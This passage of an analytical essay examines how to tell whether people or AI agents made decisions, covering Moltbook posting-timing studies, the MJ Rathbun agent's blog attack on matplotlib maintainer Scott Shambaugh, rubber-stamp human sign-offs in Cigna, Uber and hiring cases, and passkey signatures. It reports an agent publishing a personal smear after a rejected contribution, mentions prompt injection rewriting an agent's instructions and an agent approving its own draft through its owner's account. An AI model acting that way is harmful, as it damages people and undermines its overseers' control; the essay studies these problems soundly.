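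The timing study could not calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate because nobody knew for certain which of these accounts people were directing. Its main evidence came from an outage after a security breach. Moltbook went offline for what the study gives as 44 hours and reset every agent's access key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. The study concluded that the irregular accounts came back first because people were actively working them.

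The 36.9% figure seems inconsistent with the study's main result, which puts the overall share at 54.8% if "irregular" means a coefficient above 1. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the study, which covered ten days instead of fourteen. Compared with 54.8%, irregular accounts were still over-represented among the early returners, but by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.4.

The reset also affected agents that ran on a timer. They could not post again until somebody reconnected them, so an early return shows that an agent had an attentive operator, though that operator may have left it alone afterward.

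A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during the 44-hour shutdown, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of 1.02. The study would classify this agent as human-influenced unless it left out the long gap, and its description of the method mentions removing only gaps shorter than a second. Every account that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has such a gap. The test may therefore have partly detected irregularity that the shutdown caused.

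It isn't clear how long the site was down. The timing study dates the shutdown from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours. But Lewis quotes agents' posts from 1 and 2 February, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in activity on 2 February. Some of the apparent inactivity in the timing study may therefore be missing data.

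The study also checked whether irregular accounts differed in other ways, such as posting more advertising or having owners with throwaway accounts on X, the social network where owners had to confirm their agents. It found essentially no association with either content or ownership: Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. The study attributes this to timing and content reflecting different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human influence.

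### Why a punctual agent can look irregular

Lewis accepts that very regular posting can be conclusive evidence of automation, since nobody posts exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But he treats irregular posting as evidence of a person, not proof, because other things can disrupt an agent's schedule. Another account may mention the agent and trigger it early, a rate limit may make it retry later, or its operator's laptop may shut down.

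Lewis also points out that an agent can wake on time and decide not to post, and this alone can make its posts look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has the same probability *p* of posting each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then

√(1 − *p*).

If the agent posts on half its visits, the coefficient is 0.71, which the timing study would call unclear. If it posts on one visit in ten, the coefficient is 0.95. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. The length of the heartbeat makes no difference to this result, which is convenient, because Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a heartbeat of 30 minutes where the timing study assumed four hours. (Moltbook changed its instructions several times, so both may be right for different dates.)

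Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of the 40-day dataset. They called an account irregular if its coefficient was at least 0.7, and 99 of the 100 were. Yet these accounts were plainly automated. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The accounts were active in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient even when no person is typing.

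### Automated but directed

A gap of 0.012 seconds shows that software was posting, but somebody may have told the software exactly what to post. In the timing study, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all the comments collected by then, and nearly all of their comments that could be dated were from a single day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The study concluded that one person was running all four with a script. If so, the commenting was completely automated, but that person still decided to post so many comments.

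*When Agents Talk* (2026) also points out that operators of ordinary Moltbook agents write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can use these files to make it spread spam or manipulate others. An operator who has done this doesn't need to message the agent on the day it posts.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its authors with *Form Without Function*, argues that outsiders can never determine whether an agent produced a single post by itself or was directed to. For any post that an agent produced by itself, a private instruction such as "post this text in that community at 3pm" would have led to the same words at the same time. The text, timing, votes and replies are therefore compatible with both explanations.

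The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. A person could have told an agent to write a rambling post about ant colonies at 4am, but perhaps hardly anyone would. Such evidence can still shift the odds, as it does whenever the likelihood ratio isn't 1.

The same researchers accept one exception. An agent probably acted on its own if it responded to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response proves nothing, because the agent may have been waiting for its next heartbeat.

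The flat applicant could use this test. If the refusal arrives four seconds after she applies, the landlord can't have read the application. But the landlord may have told her agent to turn down anyone who cannot move in before March, in which case the refusal was still the landlord's decision. If the refusal comes the next morning, the applicant can learn almost nothing from its timing.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

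In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, the charting library. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a suspicious row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, crustaceans being a favourite OpenClaw theme. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because each matplotlib submission is supposed to have a person behind it who understands the change. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name.

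Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and a reader showed him how to extract it from GitHub. The data, which he describes on his blog, show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

Activity sustained for 59 hours is good evidence that software was running the account, because hardly anyone could keep it up that long. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator directed the attack. The operator could have sent a one-sentence instruction in the 8 hours before publication, and it would not have appeared in the GitHub data. Shambaugh also tried sorting the activity by time of day, which might have shown when the operator was awake. But the agent was often replying to other people,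 so the pattern mostly seemed to show when American users were online. Lewis found the same difficulty with agents that respond to events.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh quotes the statement at length in a later blog post. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, then gave it very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

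The operator's statement is garbled on the most important point, which is whether the operator told the agent what to say. As Shambaugh reproduces it, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Judging by the surrounding lines, the operator probably left out a "not", but no outsider can check the sentence against a record of what the operator told the agent.

### Three explanations

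Shambaugh gave his own odds for how the attack came about:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without the operator's direction or approval | 75% | The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else; the operator's account supports this |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could have messaged the agent at any time |
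| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before; people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

These are one man's judgements and were not calculated, but he explains them carefully. Much of his strongest evidence counts only against the third explanation. The 59 hours, the speed of the research and the typical AI style of the posts all suggest that a person did not do the work by hand, but they fit an agent acting on a one-line order just as well as an agent acting alone.

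The evidence that does separate the first two explanations is weaker, because most of it comes from the operator or the agent. In one comment, the agent said its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But it also said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh puts little trust in its account. The apology is also weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack and then panicked might have ordered an apology too.

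For the third explanation, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. This looks like the 54.8% from the timing study. If so, it is a share of classifiable accounts, not activity, and it includes operators who merely prompted a real agent. It is a poor reason to suspect that Rathbun was a person in disguise, though Shambaugh gives that explanation only a 5% probability.

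The 75% also depends on what counts as direction, because giving an agent a combative personality falls somewhere between a general instruction and an order. Rathbun had a "soul document", a file of personality instructions that OpenClaw loads whenever the agent starts. In it, the agent was called a "scientific programming God" and told not to "stand down" if it was right. The operator may have written those lines, or the agent may have added some of them, because OpenClaw lets agents edit the file. Shambaugh counts both possibilities as autonomous, but in an earlier blog post he had grouped an operator who writes into the file that the agent should "retaliate if someone crosses it" with one who directly orders an attack.

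### What the logs would have shown

Three records could have settled most of this: the operator's messages to the agent, the agent's log of its work, and earlier versions of the soul document. Shambaugh asked for the document's history, but the operator supplied only a copy of the text and could not say when some lines had appeared. Shambaugh had no activity logs apart from what the agent did on GitHub.

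The messages from the 8 hours before publication would matter most:

| What the log shows before the attack | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| "Write something about the man who rejected you" | The operator directed it |
| The agent sends a draft and the operator replies "fine" | The operator approved it, perhaps without reading it |
| The agent reports the rejection and the operator replies "you respond, dont ask me" | The operator knew of the dispute and left the response to the agent |
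| No messages from the operator | The agent acted alone, unless its files already told it to retaliate |

The third row is close to how the operator said they usually worked. It would make Rathbun an autonomous agent, because the operator neither chose nor approved the attack. It would also mean that the agent gave the operator a chance to step in and the operator turned it down.

An operator can delete or rewrite these records before showing them to anyone. The company that supplies the language model has a copy that is harder to tamper with. The model has no memory of earlier requests, so the agent's software has to send the relevant instructions and recent messages each time. The company therefore has much of what an investigator would want to see, for as long as it keeps the data.

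A provider can learn a lot this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. From the activity on the group's accounts, Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Someone watching from a targeted organisation could not have made that estimate, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the logs. Still, the Rathbun case lacks this kind of finding, which covers both how much the AI did and where people made the decisions.

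Even a provider can see only which account sent a message, not who typed it or whether it came from another program. Rathbun's operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a complete record, and an investigator would have needed to match records from all of them by time. If an operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider has any records.

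Moltbook could have made attribution easier by publishing each agent's instructions. *Behind the Prompt* suggests that this would partly solve the problem. In Rathbun's case, it would have shown when "Don't stand down" was added to the soul document, but it would not have revealed a private message sent that afternoon unless the platform also published private messages. Few operators would agree to that, because those messages can contain passwords and personal details.

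### Should the operator answer either way?

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than most people assume whether the operator or the agent came up with the attack. If the operator ordered it, one person can now use a hundred agents to research and smear strangers, with little risk of being traced. If the agent acted alone, anyone who runs an agent carelessly can cause the same harm. He wants platforms to enforce rules that make agents identifiable, link them to their operators and hold the operators liable.

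Holding operators responsible in both cases also makes practical sense, because they have the best evidence and choose whether to keep it. If operators were liable only for attacks that someone could prove they had ordered, their safest course would be to keep no logs and blame the agent. An operator who is liable either way has a reason to keep logs, because they might show that the attack was an accident.

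The agent posted an argument against this, saying that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee who behaves badly, while an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But an operator can switch an agent off, take away its access to a blog or require approval before it publishes anything. Rathbun's operator instead told it not to ask.

A better objection came from a reader of Shambaugh's blog, who replied that it is very important who actually did it. The reader suspected that the operator had wanted to punish Shambaugh, and worried that people would pass off deliberate harm as an innocent error by an AI system. If the operator's intent makes no difference, a person who orders a smear is treated the same as one who forgot to check on a coding agent, though most people would think the first deserves worse.

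The two positions are compatible if they apply to different consequences. The operator could have to take the post down and pay compensation in either case, while any punishment would depend on what the operator intended or should have foreseen. Ordering a takedown and compensation would require proof only of who ran the agent, but deciding on punishment would require the logs. If the logs are missing, a court would have to rely on the kind of evidence behind Shambaugh's 75%.

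Some cases would be difficult even with complete logs. Lewis notes that outsiders can hide instructions in text an agent reads, and can even get it to rewrite its own soul document. If a stranger had turned Rathbun against Shambaugh this way, the operator would have neither ordered the attack nor written the lines that led to it. They would still have put an agent online that strangers could take over and that could publish without approval. It seems fair to blame such an operator less than one who wrote the lines, and less still if they had taken precautions.

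Any of these rules would first require finding the operator. On Moltbook, a person must confirm each agent through an email address and a post on X, but in the timing study, 31% of the X accounts that owned agents had no followers, which suggests that many existed only for this purpose. Shambaugh found a few clues about Rathbun's operator but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. The landlord would be much easier to hold responsible, because the applicant knows whose flat it is. But the applicant would still need the messages between the landlord and the agent to find out whether the landlord considered the application.

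## When a person signs off on a machine's decision

Suppose the applicant for the flat gets hold of those messages. They show that the landlord pressed "approve" on a draft refusal the agent had sent her. This is a *sign-off*, meaning a person's recorded approval of something a machine prepared. It is evidence that the landlord was present, but not that she used her own judgement.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on people's tendency to over-trust machines, calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. It is sometimes easier to prove that the human didn't, because the records can show that the signer had no chance to think.

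### Seconds per decision

Six patients made this argument in a class action against Cigna, an American health insurer, in a federal court in California. According to their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), a Cigna program called PXDX checks whether Cigna accepts each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis, and denies payment if it doesn't. Cigna's doctors then allegedly sign the denials in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. The complaint alleges that they denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That figure comes from a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The litigation also includes an allegation that one doctor denied 60,000 claims in a month.

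The second figure is easy to check for plausibility. A doctor who works 160 hours in a month has 160 × 3,600 = 576,000 seconds. That allows 9.6 seconds for each of 60,000 claims if the doctor takes no breaks and does nothing else. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken Cigna's doctors 100 hours in total.

An average can hide a few careful reviews among many hasty ones, but there is a limit to how many. If the average time is *m*, the share of claims that took at least *t* cannot be more than

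*m* / *t*.

If the average review took 1.2 seconds per claim, at most 1% of the claims can have had a two-minute review, and that would leave no time for the other 99%. Even with an average of 9.6 seconds, the maximum is 8%.

The complaint describes one patient, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose doctor sent her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The scan showed a cyst. Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, saying the scan was not medically necessary, although its policy accepts such scans when a doctor suspects disease in the pelvis. If the reason for the scan was in her file, a doctor who opened it would probably have seen the mistake.

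These are all allegations. When the suit began in 2023, Cigna replied that it could not confirm that PXDX had affected these patients. It said the program checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster, and that nobody is refused care because the check happens after treatment, though the patient can still be left with the bill. Cigna is mainly arguing that a quick check is enough, and whether it is depends on what Cigna had promised. If doctors had decided in advance that a certain diagnosis never justifies a certain test, the few seconds spent on each claim would hardly matter. But the complaint cites Cigna's own policies, under which a medical director determines medical necessity, and California's requirement that insurers investigate each claim thoroughly.

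The case has moved slowly. By August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time, only two named plaintiffs remained, and Kisting-Leung was not one of them. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were giving evidence for this case and a parallel one in Connecticut at the same time. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on the 1.2-second reviews may be a long way off.

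Cigna might still be able to explain the figure, because the time between clicks leaves out any work the doctors did beforehand in another program. If they read the files first and then signed a batch at once, the log would show a second per claim. Cigna's records of who opened which file would be better evidence than the timing and should settle the question.

As with the landlord's refusal, timing can only be evidence that the signer did not review the decision properly. A doctor who had ten minutes for each claim may have spent them on something else.

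### The applications nobody opened

A reviewer may have enough time for every case but spend nearly all of it on some of them. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment by the ICO, a UK regulator, found this among employers who use software to score job applicants. Most believed that the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested to the ICO that many decisions were solely automated in practice, because managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom.

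In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejection of the reds as solely automated, even though a trained person with full authority saw each one and clicked the button. The manager weighed up the answers of a green candidate in the same round, so that candidate got a human decision.

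Average review times would not show that a manager had barely looked at some candidates. Suppose there are 200 candidates, and the manager spends ten minutes on each of the 40 rated green, two minutes on each of the 60 rated amber, and three seconds on each of the 100 rated red. The average of more than two and a half minutes per candidate would look reasonable, even though half the candidates got only three seconds each.

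An auditor should therefore sample the rejected candidates rather than all candidates or, worse, only those the firm hired. If one rejection in ten had no real review, a random sample of 30 rejections would include at least one such case 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). To recognise it, the auditor would need a record for each candidate. A rejected candidate who wants to know about her own case also needs her own record, since she could learn little about it from a clean audit of the firm.

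*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems that require more from the human reviewer only when the model is unsure. These systems either slow the reviewer down and provide extra information, or leave the case entirely to the reviewer. This design directs attention to where it is most useful, but it may also lead reviewers to approve the model's confident decisions without checking them, even though those decisions can be wrong.

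*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a reasonable argument against requiring a human in every case. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must approve each decision before it goes out, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system run and can step in. It argues that a good supervisor on the loop may protect people better than one in the loop who approves everything. That seems right, because it is hard to stay attentive while approving hundreds of cases in an afternoon. But because the ICO does not accept spot checks, most decisions under a supervisor on the loop would count as solely automated.

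The ICO allows employers to let software reject candidates if they provide the legal safeguards. In a survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. An employer who admits to automating rejections and offers a proper appeal may treat candidates better than one who pays a manager to glance at the candidates marked red.

### What the review left behind

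The best-known court case on the subject concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated each flagged case, following protocols that required staff to look beyond the software's findings, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human involvement, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

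On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument about human review for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case for the drivers, translates a passage saying that Uber had also failed to make clear its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. The court was not persuaded that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

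The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute it. The court found this enough to make it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Published summaries disagree about this outcome, but BDK's account of three drivers winning and one losing is very probably correct. WageIndicator's *April 2023* ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, just after reporting that Uber could not show the review was more than symbolic. That statement fits the 2021 judgment better. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) writes that the appeal court overturned the earlier finding, though the barrister concerned had advised the drivers' lawyer. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an academic note on the judgments, mentions that the court turned down one driver's request. Uber's reaction also suggests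 that the earlier finding was overturned. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, its spokesperson was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review" and stressed that the ruling concerned only a few British drivers.

The interview with the driver is better evidence that a human took part than a protocol requiring two trained employees to agree, even though the protocol sounds like a stronger safeguard. The protocol only describes what staff are supposed to do in every case, while the interview took place in this one. The driver was also there, so he could have denied it if Uber had made it up. An interview can also bring in facts that the software doesn't have, such as a road closure that explains a suspicious detour.

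Still, an interview does not prove that the interviewer exercised judgement, since they may have decided before the driver spoke. Other evidence should also be acceptable. If Uber had been able to produce a dated note in which a reviewer compared the flagged trips with that day's road closures, it would probably have been better evidence of thought than a short phone call.

In a much larger Uber case, from August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over account suspensions between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that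 worked on the case, gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention", so the case gives little guidance on whether a cursory human review would be enough. Uber has appealed. It says it never permanently closed the account of a suspected fraudster without human review, and it disputes that a computer permanently removed anyone for low ratings, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

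### How often the reviewer disagrees

According to WageIndicator, the court in the 2023 case had no examples or figures showing that the team in Kraków had spoken to drivers after a first warning and decided their cases based on those conversations. Such figures would have helped Uber. If they had shown that the team cleared a fifth of the drivers the software flagged, for example, it would have been hard to call the team's work symbolic.

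The share of a machine's outputs that a reviewer changes is the *override rate*. Organisations can calculate it cheaply from records they already have, but it is difficult to interpret. Say the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and the reviewer also wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct outputs. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

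Very different reviewers can end up with the same rate:

| Reviewer | Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Skims and notices only glaring errors | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Changes one case in 50 without reading any | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

So 98% agreement may mean that the reviewer is excellent or isn't reading. A regulator's minimum override rate would make things worse, because staff could meet it by behaving like the third reviewer.

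A rejection rate of zero is more informative if the machine's error rate is known. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer has approved 1,000 outputs in a row, the reviewer has let through about 20 errors. The chance that those outputs contained no errors is about one in 600 million.

It also helps to know which cases the reviewer changed. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends logging the model's uncertainty in each case, and whether and why the human agreed with the model. A reviewer who reads the cases should disagree more often when the model's uncertainty was high, because most of its mistakes should be in those cases. Someone who overrides at random will do so at about the same rate whatever the uncertainty, but could fake the expected pattern if they can see the uncertainty and know what the auditor is looking for.

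A person's near-total agreement with a machine can have legal consequences even if it is justified. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks, can be making an automated decision just by producing a score, if the bank draws strongly on it. In the case before the court, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes from the ruling that a company could follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank clerk who signs the refusals may be checking each score conscientiously, but this is hard to tell from the outcomes alone. If the scores are very accurate, a clerk who checks them will refuse nearly the same people as one who simply obeys them.

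### Planting errors

The solution is to check how the reviewer responds when the machine is known to be wrong. Airports have done something similar for years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test once they have reported or missed it. Because the airport knows which weapons are fake, it can calculate what share of them each screener catches.

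An employer could test sign-offs the same way, by slipping wrong recommendations in among the real ones and stopping them before anyone acts on them. In the ICO's case study, the employer could invent a few strong candidates and mark them red. A manager who only glances at the reds would reject them. If a reviewer misses all of 20 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of such errors overall, by the same reasoning as for the six cheaters at Twente. If they catch 18, their true rate is very likely above 70%.

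Experiments on wrong AI advice give some idea of what such tests would find. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making them all correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
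|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people were qualified, could see the image, and knew that researchers were recording their answers. When the machine's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. They still seem to have taken part in the decisions, since they presumably looked at the image, formed a view, and changed it because of the suggestion.

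This result complicates the use of planted errors to test involvement. A reviewer who misses most of them may not be reading at all, or may be reading but trusting the machine too much. The difference might not matter to an employer, since the wrong decision goes out either way, but it might matter a good deal to a court deciding whether there was "meaningful human involvement". File-access records, or a few questions to the reviewer on the day of the review, could help distinguish the two.

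Catching planted errors isn't proof of everyday diligence either, partly because planting makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an employer plants errors in one case in ten and the machine's real error rate is one in a hundred, the test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Planting fewer errors would be more realistic, but it would take longer to collect enough of them to assess any one reviewer.

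The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones. A reviewer who skims will spot an applicant aged 212, but not a plausible ranking that ignored two years of someone's work history. The results show how a reviewer usually works, but they can't establish what the reviewer did with a particular application, which is what the rejected applicant wants to know.

### Permission requests from coding agents

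Programmers who use AI agents now sign off on a machine's actions many times a day, because a coding agent typically asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic was concerned that people stop paying attention to what they approve, so it had another AI model screen the actions, leaving fewer for a person to review.

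Like any override rate, the 93% approval rate doesn't show whether programmers are paying attention. Most requests are for harmless things like running the tests again, so if 93% of them deserve approval, a perfectly attentive programmer will approve 93%. To test attention, somebody would have to plant a harmful command in a safe copy of the system and see who approves it.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that counting approvals may miss much of the supervision that matters. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is the change from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A check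 that counted only approvals would find less human involvement among them. That result might be correct for a particular action, such as deleting a file, if the user was away when the agent did it.

### Who has to prove it

The organisation that made the decision holds all of this evidence. In civil cases, though, the person who relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Article 150 of the Dutch code of civil procedure sets out this rule, with exceptions for special rules and for reasonableness and fairness. Applied strictly, it would require a driver in London to prove that nobody in Kraków had considered his case. After an earlier Amsterdam ruling, drivers' unions complained that too much of the burden fell on workers, according to Pitane Blue.

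The appeal court's approach was more favourable to the drivers, since it was Uber that lost for lack of evidence. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), hosted by Leiden University, raise the possibility that one of that day's judgments partly reversed the burden of proof. It may not have, because a Dutch court can also treat a claim as established when the other side has not disputed it in enough detail, without formally moving the burden. By BDK Advokati's account, something close to this happened to Uber, which did not adequately dispute that it had profiled the three drivers or explain what its staff had done. The fourth driver lost in much the same way, because he did not challenge Uber's statement about the interview.

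Workers could make a better case if they could see how the company reached its decision, and data protection law gives people a right to that information. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, a rival of Uber, to explain the logic of an automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. But in 2023 the appeal court held that the right covers only decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian regulator, which has ordered an explanation even where the decision was not fully automated. Under the appeal court's reading, a driver has to show that no human was really involved before getting the information that would show whether one was.

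Putting the burden on the organisation would avoid this, and the GDPR already requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Like an agent's operator, the organisation controls the evidence, and it can keep a log cheaply. American procedure provides some of the same benefit through discovery. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case still have to prove their claims, but Cigna had to give them its documents and let them question its staff.

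The objection to a duty to record reasons is that an honest reviewer who kept no notes will lose if the decision is challenged. This seems fair for a firm that rejects thousands of people a year, because it should expect challenges, but it is harsher for a landlord with one flat. The duty may also produce written reasons without a real review, since a busy manager can ask the same AI system to fill in the box for "why did you agree?" An auditor could check whether some of the reasons mention anything that the machine's report left out.

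### When signing is enough

Some rules avoid the problem by making the signer responsible. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. This applies whether the lawyer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the document. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court said that someone who signs represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment", so signing without doing so is misleading.

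A court applied the rule to a filing prepared with AI in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 together, without having to determine how much of the text came from a machine or how long LoDuca had looked at it.

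A lawyer who signs a filing after a reasonable inquiry has not broken Rule 11, even if the filing contains an error. The rule works well for invented cases because anyone who had looked for one would have failed to find it, so the error shows that nobody checked. It would work less well for the landlord's ranking of applicants. Careful landlords sometimes choose bad tenants, so a poor choice doesn't prove that she failed to read the applications.

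The main objection to holding the signer responsible is that it can punish someone who had no real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame when a technological system fails, which protects the system and its makers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) takes a similar view of public bodies. Of the 19 policies it discusses that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 include a right to human intervention. The paper argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies let agencies and software vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

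The objection is strong against a sign-off like LoDuca's, because he could have looked up the cases in an afternoon and was free not to sign. It is very weak against a hiring manager with two days to get through 800 applications, or a doctor whose employer expected 60,000 decisions a month. The doctor could, and perhaps should, refuse to sign what he hasn't read, but his employer would have set a pace that made reading impossible. Punishing only the doctor wouldn't change that pace.

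Rule 11 has changed in this direction. In 1989 the Supreme Court read it as allowing a penalty only against the lawyer who signed, not the firm. Since 1993 the rule has said that the firm normally shares responsibility. A similar rule for other sign-offs would give employers a reason to allow enough time for the review. It would not affect the landlord, who has no employer to share the blame with and, with only one flat, already had enough time.

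## Signed approvals and proof that a person was present

The complaint against Cigna assumes that doctors signed the denials, but the applicant for the flat can't be sure that the landlord approved the refusal herself. If the landlord's AI agent can use her account on a letting website, it can press "approve" on its own draft, and the website's log will show the same click as if she had pressed it. The website could guard against this by accepting a refusal only with a signature that the landlord's phone produces after she touches a sensor or enters a PIN.

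### How a device signs

Most phones and browsers already have the technology for this. Passkeys, which let people sign in without a password, are based on *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from W3C, the main standards body for the web. W3C published the third version on 25 August 2026. That version standardized passkey features that browsers had offered since 2024, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

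When the landlord registers, her phone creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but can't make them. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the phone or the service that manages her passkeys. Each later approval then has five steps:

1. The website sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
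2. The browser adds the website's address and passes both to the phone.
3. The phone asks for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The phone signs with the private key.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent.

The signature covers two sets of data:

signature = Sign(private key, device data + hash(browser data))

A *hash* is a short code calculated from some data that changes if the data change. The browser data include the challenge and the website's address, and the device data record what kind of check the phone made. An agent could not reuse an old signature, because the next challenge would be different. A fake letting website could not use a signature it collected either, because the signed data would contain the wrong address.

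### Who touched the device

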